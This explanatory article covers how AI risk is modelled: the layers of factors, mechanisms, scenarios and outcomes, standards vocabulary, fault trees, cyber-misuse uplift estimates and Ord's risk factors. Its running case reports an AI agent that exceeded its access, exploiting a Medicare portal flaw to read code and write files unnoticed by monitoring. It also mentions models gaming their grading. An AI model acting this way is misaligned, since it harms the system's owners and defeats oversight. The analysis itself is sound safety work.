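# Factors, mechanisms, scenarios and outcomes in AI risk modelling

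## The four layers of a risk analysis and the words used for them

AI risk modelling is the attempt to work out how artificial intelligence could cause harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Its methods come largely from older work on reactors, aircraft and chemical plants. AI developers, government institutes, academic researchers and others who practise it describe four layers of one causal story. Factors are broad conditions, such as how capable AI systems are or how hard companies compete. Mechanisms are the specific processes by which a system goes wrong. Scenarios are courses of events, and outcomes are the final results, such as deaths or lost money. Many disputes about AI risk are between people who are looking at different layers.

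### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. The incident was small and well documented, which makes it a convenient example to sort into layers.

The course of events is the best documented part. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline based largely on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent, whose task was to research medical spending, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time, it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which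 the agency Services Australia runs. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, according to White, in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*; it was still the 18th in the United States.) According to OpenAI, a weakness in the portal's public interface let the model run commands on the server without logging in. The model used this to read parts of the portal's internal code and configuration, get a list of files, and write and reopen a small test file.

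OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs. Staff there found the message the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and Albanese told the public on 23 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed before a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without the email. Even in this layer, one step is disputed. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI regarded the agent's dealings with the Institute of Health and Welfare as apparently consistent with public access. That view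 is hard to reconcile with a failed attempt to access non-public data.

Several of the conditions are also on record. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the breach happened during internal training and evaluation. The agent lacked the safeguards usual in public models and could reach the live internet. OpenAI has since cut off that access in its research environments and gives models stored copies of web pages instead. The company also told Australians that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff, which implies that the monitoring in place in June did not. The portal itself had a security vulnerability. The market incentives to build more capable systems quickly are a more remote condition. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*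 gives them as a reason for regulation, but it is much harder to establish whether they contributed to this breach, and a single incident is not enough to do so.

Public sources explain the technical part of the mechanism, but what happened inside the model is unclear. A flaw let an outsider run instructions on the server, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". OpenAI classes such incidents as "misalignment", which Information Age explains as AI systems taking actions that their human users did not intend. That definition covers the behaviour but not its cause. Training might have rewarded completing tasks without penalising unauthorised access. The model might have failed to distinguish public data from restricted data, or might have misidentified a live government website as part of a test. The press accounts of OpenAI's email and of Kwon's testimony do not show which explanation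 is right, and each would need a different fix. For instance, changing what training rewards would do little for a model that misidentifies real websites as parts of a test.

SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported Albanese's statement that the government did not, at that stage, believe the agent had accessed personal information. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or credentials, deleted anything or kept a way back in. That doesn't prove that none of this happened, especially after a gap of months, but nothing public contradicts the finding. The known consequences are staff hours, a government taskforce, an apology and a legal question that was still open in October. PM&C judged that the incident mattered more for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness than for its immediate effects on computer systems.

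### Factor, mechanism, scenario, outcome

A *factor* is a quantity, or a condition that can be more or less present, and it can rise or fall without anything going wrong. People study factors to learn under what conditions harm becomes more likely. Some factors are narrow, like an agent's access to the live internet. Others are *aggregate factors*, broad variables that sum up many conditions. For example, "AI capability" covers skill at programming, planning, persuasion and much else, and "intensity of competition" covers everything from release dates to hiring. The evidence consists of measurements and comparisons, such as test scores, spending figures, or incident rates at companies with stronger and weaker monitoring. It is usually plentiful but indirect. A higher test score shows that a model got better at the test, but not how much more harm to expect. Reading the score as a level of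 risk is an example of *collapsing the layers*, which means treating an item of one layer as though it belonged to another.

A *mechanism* is the process by which something goes wrong. The same process can occur in many places. For example, a model that has learned to game its grading may do so in a coding exercise, in a customer's database or in a safety test. Because mechanisms recur, researchers can study them with experiments. They could give an agent a hundred research tasks in which the permitted route is blocked, tell it in half of them to stay on public pages, and count how often it goes beyond those pages in each half. They can also read the model's written reasoning or examine its internal workings. Such work alone can't establish how much damage will result, which in the case of gamed grading is usually a few hours of someone's wasted time.

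A *scenario* is a sequence of events with a starting point and actors. The order of events matters. For example, if OpenAI's staff had seen the agent's failed attempt on the first agency as it happened, they could have stopped the agent before it tried the second. Analysts can study scenarios that have already occurred through logs, emails and testimony. Scenarios that have not occurred, such as an AI takeover, have no recorded frequency, so analysts must piece a case together from near misses, partial tests, historical parallels and expert judgement. Security specialists often use a *threat model*, which describes who or what could cause a harm and by which steps. It usually includes both a mechanism and a scenario.

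The *outcome* is the end state that people care about, such as a number of deaths, a financial loss or human extinction. It needs a unit, and it doesn't include how it came about. A thousand deaths are the same outcome whether a terrorist or a faulty hospital system caused them. Death registers, insurance claims and company accounts are evidence for outcomes of ordinary size, but there can be no such record for extinction. Analysts also partly choose which event counts as the end state. The exposure of non-public files is an outcome for Services Australia, but for someone who studies catastrophes it is a minor event, of interest for what it reveals about the agent. The layers are therefore positions in an analysis, and an analyst who changes the end point will sometimes have to move other items to different layers.

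### "Risk" as a name for all four

In ordinary English, "risk" can refer to any of the four layers. Competition between laboratories, models gaming their grading, an AI takeover and extinction can all be called risks. Published catalogues of AI risks often list such items side by side, which causes problems when somebody counts or ranks them. For example, a risk register could list the Medicare breach under weak monitoring, misaligned agents, intrusion into government systems and loss of confidential data. Adding up those entries would count one morning's events four times.

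Standards bodies have tried to make these terms more consistent, and two of their documents matter most here. ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) is a joint guide from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission for people who write safety standards. ISO 31000 (2018) gives organisations of any kind guidelines on managing risk.

| Term | Document | Meaning | Nearest layer |
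|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Guide 51 | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | Outcome |
| Hazard | Guide 51 | A potential source of harm | Factor or mechanism |
| Hazardous event | Guide 51 | An event that can cause harm | A step in a scenario |
| Risk | Guide 51 | The probability that harm occurs, combined with its severity | None: a measure over the whole path |
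| Risk source | ISO 31000 | An element that alone or with others can give rise to risk | Factor or mechanism |
| Event | ISO 31000 | An occurrence, or a change in a set of circumstances | A step in a scenario |
| Consequence | ISO 31000 | The outcome of an event, as it affects objectives | Outcome |
| Risk | ISO 31000 | The effect of uncertainty on objectives | None: it spans the whole path |

Risk is not one of the four layers in either document. Under Guide 51, it is a measure that an analyst can state only after following a path to its end. A note to the definition divides the probability into exposure to a hazardous situation, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The guide does not prescribe how to combine probability with severity. Many analysts multiply them, so that a 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000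 deaths both come to ten expected deaths. Others do not treat these two prospects as equal, which the definition also allows.

ISO 31000 defines consequences more broadly than Guide 51 defines harm. An "effect" is any deviation from what an organisation expected, welcome or unwelcome, and an "objective" can be anything the organisation is trying to achieve. In the Medicare case, nobody was hurt and, on OpenAI's account, the agent deleted nothing, so there was little or no harm as Guide 51 defines it. But Services Australia presumably aimed to keep non-public files non-public, and it failed, so the breach clearly had a consequence under ISO 31000. Two competent analysts could disagree about whether the breach did damage simply because they used different standards.

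Neither vocabulary has a separate word for mechanism. "Hazard" and "risk source" both cover conditions, such as an agent's access to the live internet, and processes, such as its tendency to push past a blocked route. ISO 31000 even allows an event to be a risk source, so a step in one scenario can be a cause in another. That is reasonable for a general guideline, since an event such as a factory fire can lead to further trouble, but it means the term alone doesn't identify the layer. This matters when reading the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which uses "risk source" under its own definitions.

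### The joins between the layers

Each step from one layer to the next rests on a causal assumption. For the step from factors to mechanisms, the assumption is that conditions make a process more or less likely. Live internet access made it possible for the agent to trespass on a real website, and the missing safeguards presumably made this more likely. Access did not make the agent trespass, since a great many runs with it presumably ended without incident.

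A mechanism is assumed to lead to a scenario when a process sets off a course of events, which happens only if there is an opening for it. If the portal had not had the flaw, the same agent with the same tendencies might have failed, and the attempt would have gone unreported. Scenarios then produce outcomes, and how bad an outcome is depends heavily on the circumstances where the events end. If the same steps had succeeded against a server full of patient records, the sequence would have looked almost identical, but the loss would have been far greater.

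Evidence about one link between layers does not carry over to the others. If an experiment showed that models push past blocked routes in a fifth of trials, researchers would still need a survey of government portals to learn how many have security holes. Analysts often make a stronger assumption, usually without stating it, that each layer acts only on the next. The Medicare case gives some reason to doubt this, because weak monitoring affected both how the breach began and how long it went unnoticed. It left the agent free to carry on, and it helps explain why nearly two months passed before OpenAI had the breach on record.

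### Four places to start

Analysts disagree about where on this path to begin. Some start from scenarios. They write out a chain of events and estimate the probability of each step and the size of the harm at the end, because decision-makers can use and challenge numbers. Others start from aggregate factors, arguing that a few broad conditions drive many risks and that nobody can list every way things might go wrong. Many researchers who work on AI models start from mechanisms, because they may be able to fix a process that they can reproduce in a laboratory. Some risk modellers want every layer in one causal network, a diagram of variables connected by arrows, where a shared cause appears once and its effects can be traced along every path that leads from it.

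They disagree on four questions. The first is whether an aggregate such as capability can be a cause, since there are many ways to raise it and they have different effects. The second is whether analysts can keep the layers apart in practice, since conditions act at several points and harms change the conditions in turn. The third is whether breaking a risk into steps gives a better estimate than a direct guess, or only adds more places to make errors. The fourth is whether a rule should apply to what a model can do, how it behaves, the chain of events that a developer must guard against, or the amount of harm that society will accept.

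Most practitioners mix starting points to suit the task. For example, the measures that OpenAI described to Australians address all four layers. Blocking live internet access changes a condition. The "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power that, according to Kwon, now goes to improving alignment is aimed at mechanisms, whatever they turn out to be. Monitoring that calls in a human reviewer is meant to cut a scenario short, and the promise to notify affected organisations sooner, even with partial information, can only limit the damage after a breach.

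## Starting from scenarios: chains of events with probabilities and harms

Analysts who start from scenarios hold that a risk is a set of things that could happen, each with a likelihood and a consequence. The risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick put forward this definition in 1981, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, build their account of AI risk on it and on Guide 51. To state a risk, an analyst has to say what can happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. In symbols, a risk R is a set of triplets,

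R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …},

where s is a scenario, p its likelihood and x its consequence. Multiplying each p by its x and adding up the results gives the expected harm, which the full set of triplets breaks down by scenario.

A capability score does not show who would use the model, whom they would attack, how often they would succeed or what the victims would lose. If every company patched its servers, the risk from hackers who use the model would fall, but the model's score would not change. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, never as its output. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field that followed a workshop with 22 experts, likewise classes capabilities as risk sources.

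An estimate in deaths or dollars can also be compared with figures from other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that this limit equals one such failure in 114,155 aircraft-years.

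Numbers also make it easier to find out who is wrong. An analyst can defend a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime whatever happens, but would struggle to defend a predicted tenfold rise in losses if losses stayed flat. When two experts arrive at different totals, they can find the step in the chain where they disagree, which usually gives them a narrower question to resolve. Even without numbers, writing out the chain shows which steps have no supporting evidence.

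### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers have two standard ways of drawing such chains. One is the event tree, which runs forward in time from a starting event, such as a burst cooling pipe in a reactor. The tree branches at each later point where a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it.

A fault tree works backward from a bad result, such as a damaged reactor core. The analyst asks what would have to happen to produce it, and repeats the question for each cause until the remaining causes are events whose frequency somebody can estimate. Logic gates join the causes. An AND gate requires every cause to be present, and an OR gate requires at least one. The finished tree shows which small combinations of failures are enough to produce the bad result.

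Either an event tree or a fault tree can model the Medicare breach. An event tree could start with the agent's failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare, then branch on whether anyone stops the run, whether the next site has a flaw the agent can use, and whether the agent reaches patient records. In June 2026, nobody stopped the run, the next site had a usable flaw and, as far as anyone has found, the agent did not reach patient records. A fault tree could start from stolen patient records and work backwards. For records to be stolen, the agent must get into a server AND the records must be within its reach. To get in, it needs a software flaw OR a working password. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a usable flaw is 0.1 and the chance of finding a password is 0.2. If the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 0.28. If records are within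 reach on one server in four, the chance that they are stolen is 0.28 × 0.25, or 7%.

According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of both trees was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts faced a problem similar to the one AI analysts face now. There was no record of severe accidents at large commercial reactors from which to estimate their frequency, but engineers knew roughly how often pumps, valves and operators failed. The trees let them combine these failure rates to estimate the probability of a severe accident.

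Critics attacked the study's treatment of uncertainty, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began with minor faults, which a stuck valve and operator mistakes made much worse. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, while the study had found that smaller leaks and ordinary disturbances contributed more to the danger. The trees were therefore useful for ranking the paths to an accident, even though many experts did not trust the totals.

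### From a test score to dollars a year

Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals for AI risk models. One of them is the scenario method of Murray and colleagues, who work mostly at the non-profit SaferAI. (Murray is also a co-author of the comparison.) For deliberate misuse, the method comes down to one multiplication:

annual risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

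The analysts work in six steps. They begin by choosing scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a vector (the type of attack). For cyberattacks, they take the targets from government lists of critical industries and the actors from a scale by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The scale runs from OC1 (amateur hackers) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). This produces 560 combinations, too many to model, so the analysts drop the implausible ones, favour those with a historical record, and look for scenarios in which AI would make a real difference to the attackers.

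Next, the analysts split each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate. They divide the probability of success most finely, because a single number for it would hide the most detail. For cyberattacks, they take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker objectives such as "initial access" (getting into the network) and "lateral movement" (spreading from one machine to others). They leave out any step that an attacker could skip, and any whose failure another step already covers. They stop splitting where finer steps would force experts to guess which route an attacker takes.

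The third step is to estimate a baseline value of every quantity for attackers who get no useful help from AI. The estimates are based on historical rates, case studies and review by a specialist. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues gave one of them twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning. The reviewer objected to all three. That is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and spotting planted errors is easier than getting the true values right.

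Fourth, the analysts choose indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that are relevant to the quantities in the model. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and rank the tasks by difficulty. Incident reports and uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI, would be more direct evidence, but incident reports are scarce, and uplift studies are expensive and soon out of date.

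The fifth step connects the indicators to the risk. Experts answer questions about how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI system would be to complete a given step of the attack, if a particular task were the hardest the system could solve. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. Then they discuss their answers as a group and estimate again. Each question assumes a different level of ability, so the answers form a curve that maps benchmark scores to probabilities. The difference from the baseline is the uplift, the risk that AI adds.

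Finally, a computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value for each quantity from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, records the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results form a distribution of annual losses, which shows, for example, "a 10% chance that losses exceed $1 billion". Combining only the extreme values would be misleading, because the quantities are very unlikely to all be at their highest plausible values.

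### A worked example

Suppose, for example, that 20 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of attack three times a year. The attack has three steps, which succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a successful attack costs the victim $5 million. The groups make 60 attempts a year, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the expected number of successful attacks is 1.2 a year and the expected loss is $6 million a year.

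Now an AI system arrives that could help in two ways.

| Change | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 0.02 | $6 million |
| Weakest step doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 | 60 | 0.04 | $12 million |
| 30 groups instead of 20 | 90 | 0.02 | $9 million |
| Both | 90 | 0.04 | $18 million |

Separately, the better third step adds $6 million and the extra groups add $3 million. Together they add $12 million, $3 million more than the sum, because the new groups also benefit from the easier step. An evaluator who tested the two effects separately and added them up would underestimate the risk, and might judge each ability tolerable when the combination is not. This is one of the main arguments for modelling the whole chain.

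The example also shows why analysts look for the weakest step. Doubling the probability of any of the three steps would double the loss. But the first step already succeeds half the time, so help could at most double its probability, whereas the third step's probability could in principle rise tenfold. Halving the probability of any step would halve the loss, so the best place for a defender to intervene is wherever halving is easiest.

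The calculation assumes that 0.4 is the chance that a group that has passed the first step also passes the second, and that the extra groups are as skilled as the original ones. If AI mostly attracts beginners, the $18 million figure is too high.

### Nine cyberattack scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each of two pairs, the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, to test whether AI lets attackers move up to larger victims. Its indicators are Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

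The one baseline they published in full concerns criminal groups of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal data, encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom for both. Few of the inputs come straight from statistics. To estimate the number of groups, the researchers assumed that ransomware suppliers have 700 partners, that about 200 of these are groups of the right size, and that 40% of those target companies of this kind. Based on survey figures, they estimated that 40% of the remaining groups both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software vulnerability, which leaves about ten groups.

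| Baseline quantity | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

Multiplying the probabilities of the attack's steps gives a 6.4% chance of success. With a rounded harm of $0.8 million, the baseline is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. Most of that is the cost of recovery, since the researchers assume that only 30% of victims pay. As a check, they scaled up the model's implied ransom income to cover all ransomware partners and got about $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that one firm reported for actual payments in 2024. This is a useful check on the product of the factors but not on each factor, since half as many groups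 making twice as many attempts would give the same result.

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the uplift, and nine agreed. For this one scenario, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. Repeating that for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much expert time, so for those the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five different security specialists. A human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

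The study compares the baseline with two levels of AI. One matches the best benchmark results as of October 2025, when the leading systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The other is a hypothetical system that can solve even the hardest tasks in the models. After another year of progress, the attackers' tools are probably closer to the second level than the first.

At the October 2025 level, expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase in amateur phishing. The simulated experts explained that AI was already good at writing personal emails and gathering information about victims. At the higher level, estimated losses were well above those for October 2025. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' answers put the most likely loss at about $103 million a year with the AI of October 2025 and $196 million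 with the hypothetical system. Nine in ten simulated results fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion in the first case, and between $30 million and $2.9 billion in the second. (The $103 million looks like the baseline of $102 million, but the two are not comparable. One is the peak of a simulated distribution, and the other a plain product of most likely values.)

The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where estimated losses fell. Some of the simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The researchers also point out that the language model's ranges in these scenarios were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same, so some of the apparent fall is a by-product of how the language model represents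 uncertainty.

To find out where the uplift came from, Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint result among its contributors. Because the formula is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and each quantity's share is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which it grew. In the invented example, losses triple when the weakest step doubles and the number of groups rises by half. The doubling's share is log 2 ÷ log 3, or 63%, and the extra groups' share is log 1.5 ÷ log 3, or 37%.

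In this calculation, none of the four quantities was the main driver in all nine scenarios. The number of actors, the chance of success or the harm per attack could be the main driver in one scenario and barely matter in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. Among the steps of an attack, five stood out: initial access, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, spreading through the network, and the final damage. Even these varied a good deal, and in some scenarios the estimated chance of initial access went down. On these estimates, a single measure of hacking ability is a poor guide to risk, because the same gain in ability raises losses by different amounts and through different routes, depending on who attacks whom.

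In the one scenario that both human experts and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounds these gaps, and the experts' estimates of the total increase were sometimes more than ten times as large as the model's. The eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore understate the uplift. However, the risk models are based on the assumptions that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not react to it, and both push the estimates up. The researchers rightly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The pattern across scenarios is more informative than any of the totals, though it too comes mostly from a language model's judgement.

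Some of the results can at least be tested. One of the ransomware models predicts that attacks per group will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, enough that companies that track cybercrime should notice. If they see no such rise, something in the model is wrong. A rise would be harder to interpret, because AI and criminals' habits are changing at the same time.

### Listing hazards before scenarios

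Analysts who choose scenarios by their historical record tend to model what has already happened. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias but defend it for a twelve-month forecast, because they expect new kinds of attack to be a small part of the total in that period. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, are less willing to accept it. Probabilistic risk assessment is the engineering practice built around event and fault trees. They argue that its usual form suits machines whose parts have known failure rates. An AI model has no such parts, and it can fail in ways its designers did not anticipate.

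Their method therefore starts with the system and comes to scenarios later. The assessor goes through a list of the system's aspects under four headings: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using the live internet) and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, the assessor asks what could go wrong if the system is good at it and what could go wrong if the system is bad at it. The assessor then traces pathways forward from the aspects to harm in society, and backward from the harm.

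A search that starts with actors and their past attacks could easily have missed the Medicare breach, which had no criminal group behind it and no intent to steal. An assessor who came to "live internet access" on a list of affordances would at least have had to ask what an unsupervised agent might do with it, though they might still not have thought of a government statistics portal.

Wisakanto and colleagues also avoid exact probabilities. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands that can each span a factor of ten or more, and document the assumptions behind every choice. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the likelihood of a harmful scenario is the chance that a capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it if it does, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. If the capability certainly exists and the other two chances are each between 1 in 100 and 1 in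 10, the likelihood is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. That range is wide, but the evidence on a novel risk may not support a narrower one.

The wider search takes more work. Murray and colleagues object that it leaves the assessor with a potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios, and someone still has to decide which ones to model in detail. Starting from known scenarios seems the better use of experts' time for ransomware, which has a long record of attacks. AI agents acting on their own have much less of a record, so the case for examining the system first is stronger.

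### Harms without a chain

Both methods need a path from a starting point to a harm, but some harms develop too gradually to have a clear one. For example, AI might take over more and more routine accounting. No firm would dismiss anyone, but each year many firms would hire one fewer trainee. Ten years later, young people in the region would struggle to find office work, and experienced accountants would be scarce because firms had trained too few.

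The formula for misuse does not work here because there is no attacker and it is unclear what would count as an attempt. Each firm's decision "succeeds" and does almost no harm by itself. The damage comes from thousands of such decisions together, and from how earlier ones change the conditions for later ones. An analyst also cannot look for the weakest link, because there is no step whose failure would stop the process.

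Murray and colleagues have tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks. They believe it will carry over to biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, because these risks have an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They note that loss of control has no baseline without AI in the usual sense. They do not claim that the method carries over to bias or labour market disruption, where effects spread and build up over time.

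An analyst can always define an event to use as a scenario, for example that unemployment among people under 25 passes 20% within five years. This event has a probability and a harmful consequence, so it fits Kaplan and Garrick's definition. But it is hard to break into steps, because its probability depends on how fast firms adopt AI, how quickly new kinds of work appear and how well schools adapt. These conditions are matters of degree rather than steps that succeed or fail. They also influence one another and would affect many other outcomes. The scenario still gives the analyst a definite question, but answering it mostly means estimating how those broad conditions will change.

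## Starting from aggregate factors: conditions that raise or lower many risks at once

Some analysts start from these broad conditions and turn to scenarios later, if at all. They accept that every harm results from a particular course of events, but they doubt that anyone can list all the important ones in advance. They also think people can often make many of them less likely without knowing which would have happened.

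The history of nuclear weapons supports starting from aggregate factors. From 1945 people feared that these weapons might end civilisation, but scientists did not describe nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, until 1982 and 1983. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the early fear was reasonable even though nobody had yet found the right mechanism. An analyst in 1960 who listed every known path from nuclear war to extinction would have missed nuclear winter, but a diplomat who made nuclear war less likely that year would still have reduced the danger from it.

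Scenarios also share causes. Fear of falling behind a rival could lead a company to shorten its safety tests, a government to rush an autonomous weapon into service, and both to keep quiet about accidents. An analyst who models these as separate chains has to estimate the effect of rivalry several times, and may not notice that reducing rivalry would lower all of these risks.

OpenAI's response to the Medicare breach follows the same logic on a small scale. Cutting off live internet access keeps agents away from real websites, regardless of why one of them trespassed. Live access is a narrow condition that a company can remove, whereas rivalry between states is a far broader one that no one can simply end.

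### Ord's existential risk factors

Ord set out this way of thinking in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. An *existential risk factor* is a condition or event that may not cause such a catastrophe by itself but makes one more likely, or leaves people less able to respond. A *security factor*, such as strong international institutions, does the opposite. Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers, which might well leave most people alive but could drive governments to use weapons of mass destruction or invent worse ones.

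To measure a factor's importance, Ord imagines a button that removes it and estimates how far the total risk would fall:

importance of a factor = probability of catastrophe as things are − probability of catastrophe without the factor.

He took the idea partly from public health, where researchers estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking contributes to cancer, heart disease and other illnesses, so the estimate includes cases of all of them.

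Risk factors and direct risks can be compared by how many percentage points each adds to total existential risk. Ord put the total over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that about a tenth of it would disappear if the great powers were certain not to go to war. That is about 1.7 percentage points, while the risk from asteroids is far below 1%. Yet he told Wiblin and colleagues that people who worry about existential risk tend to see someone who works on asteroids as a colleague and someone who works on relations between China and America as an outsider.

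The invented numbers below show how the measure works for two factors. To keep the example simple, at most one of the three catastrophes can happen, so their probabilities can be added.

| | Engineered pandemic | AI | Nuclear war | Total | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | 3% | 8% | 1% | 12% | |
| No hostility between great powers | 2% | 6% | 0.5% | 8.5% | 3.5 points |
| No secrecy about dangerous research | 2% | 5% | 1% | 8% | 4 points |
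| Neither | 1.5% | 4% | 0.5% | 6% | 6 points |

The two separate falls add up to 7.5 points, but removing both factors lowers the risk by only 6. Hostile governments keep more secrets, so ending the hostility would also end some of the secrecy. Ending the rest would then lower the risk by 2.5 points instead of 4. Ord likewise notes that his own estimates need not add up to the total risk.

The opposite happens when either hostility or secrecy would be enough by itself to cause a particular catastrophe. Removing only one would not prevent it, so an analyst who tested them one at a time would give both an importance of zero.

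A large fall also doesn't mean that the factor is the best one to work on, since no one can actually remove a whole factor. Suppose the best available treaty would remove a twentieth of the effect of hostility, and the best available reporting scheme a hundredth of the effect of secrecy. The treaty would then lower the total risk by about 0.18 points and the scheme by 0.04, although secrecy is the larger factor. The measure also leaves out how much worse things could get. If hostility is likely to grow and push the total from 12% to 15%, preventing that would avoid a 3-point rise that doesn't appear in the table. This concern applies to Ord's main example. He later wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war, and that the situation was markedly worse than anyone had expected while he was writing the book.

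Ord is sceptical of scenarios in which two rare disasters strike together. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. A factor therefore matters most when it adds a little to a risk that is already large. He put the direct existential risk from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the century, and guessed that its importance as a factor was between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, mainly because it strains governments and international relations. He also suggested that this strain might raise the largest risks by a tenth. He put the two largest at about 10% for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. If both are a tenth higher than they would be without climate change, removing it would lower the total by about 1.2 points, which is above his range. Ord offered these numbers as a rough sketch and invited others to do better. They are good enough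 to show that great-power war probably matters more than asteroids, but too rough to rank two factors of similar importance.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Ord's measure shows how much a factor matters but not where it acts. For that, many analysts use an equation from the study of disasters. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, apply it to AI:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

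Here "hazard" means how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with it. Vulnerability is how easily it damages them. A driver can reduce the hazard of a crash by slowing down, exposure by choosing safer roads, and vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt. In the Medicare breach, the hazard was an agent inclined to go beyond public data. Live internet access exposed the portal to the agent, and the software flaw made the portal vulnerable.

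Hendrycks and Mazeika sort safety research in the same way. Alignment research reduces hazards by aiming for systems without dangerous goals or tendencies. Monitoring reduces exposure to hazards by spotting them, and robustness research reduces vulnerability by helping systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Systemic safety, their term for work that includes improving institutional decision-making and defending against malicious use, can reduce all three.

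They warn that "×" merely indicates interaction. The terms depend on one another, in that a flaw does no damage if no attacker can reach it, but halving exposure does not always halve the risk. Suppose that an agent tries one website after another until it finds one it can break into, and that each site has a 10% chance of having a usable flaw. If it can reach 40 sites, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5%. If it can reach only 20, the chance is still 87.8%, so halving exposure cuts the risk by only about a ninth.

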